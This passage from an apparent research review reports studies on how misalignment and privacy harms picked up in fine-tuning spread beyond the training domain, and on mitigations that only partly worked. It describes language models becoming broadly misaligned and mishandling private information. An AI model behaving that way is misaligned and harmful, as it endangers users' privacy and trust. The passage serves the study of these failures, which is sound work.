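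The rate of a behaviour in the training domain can also become a less reliable guide to its rate elsewhere when developers try to suppress the spread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a training stage designed to prevent broad misalignment and found that misalignment in the training domain did not track misalignment elsewhere. Harmless features of the training data, such as the style of the responses, still spread to other settings.

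Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the harm to privacy by adding general safety examples to the training data. This did not reliably help, even with four times as many safety examples as original training examples. Adding good answers to questions about privacy greatly reduced the harm, but choosing such examples requires knowing where the behaviour will spread.
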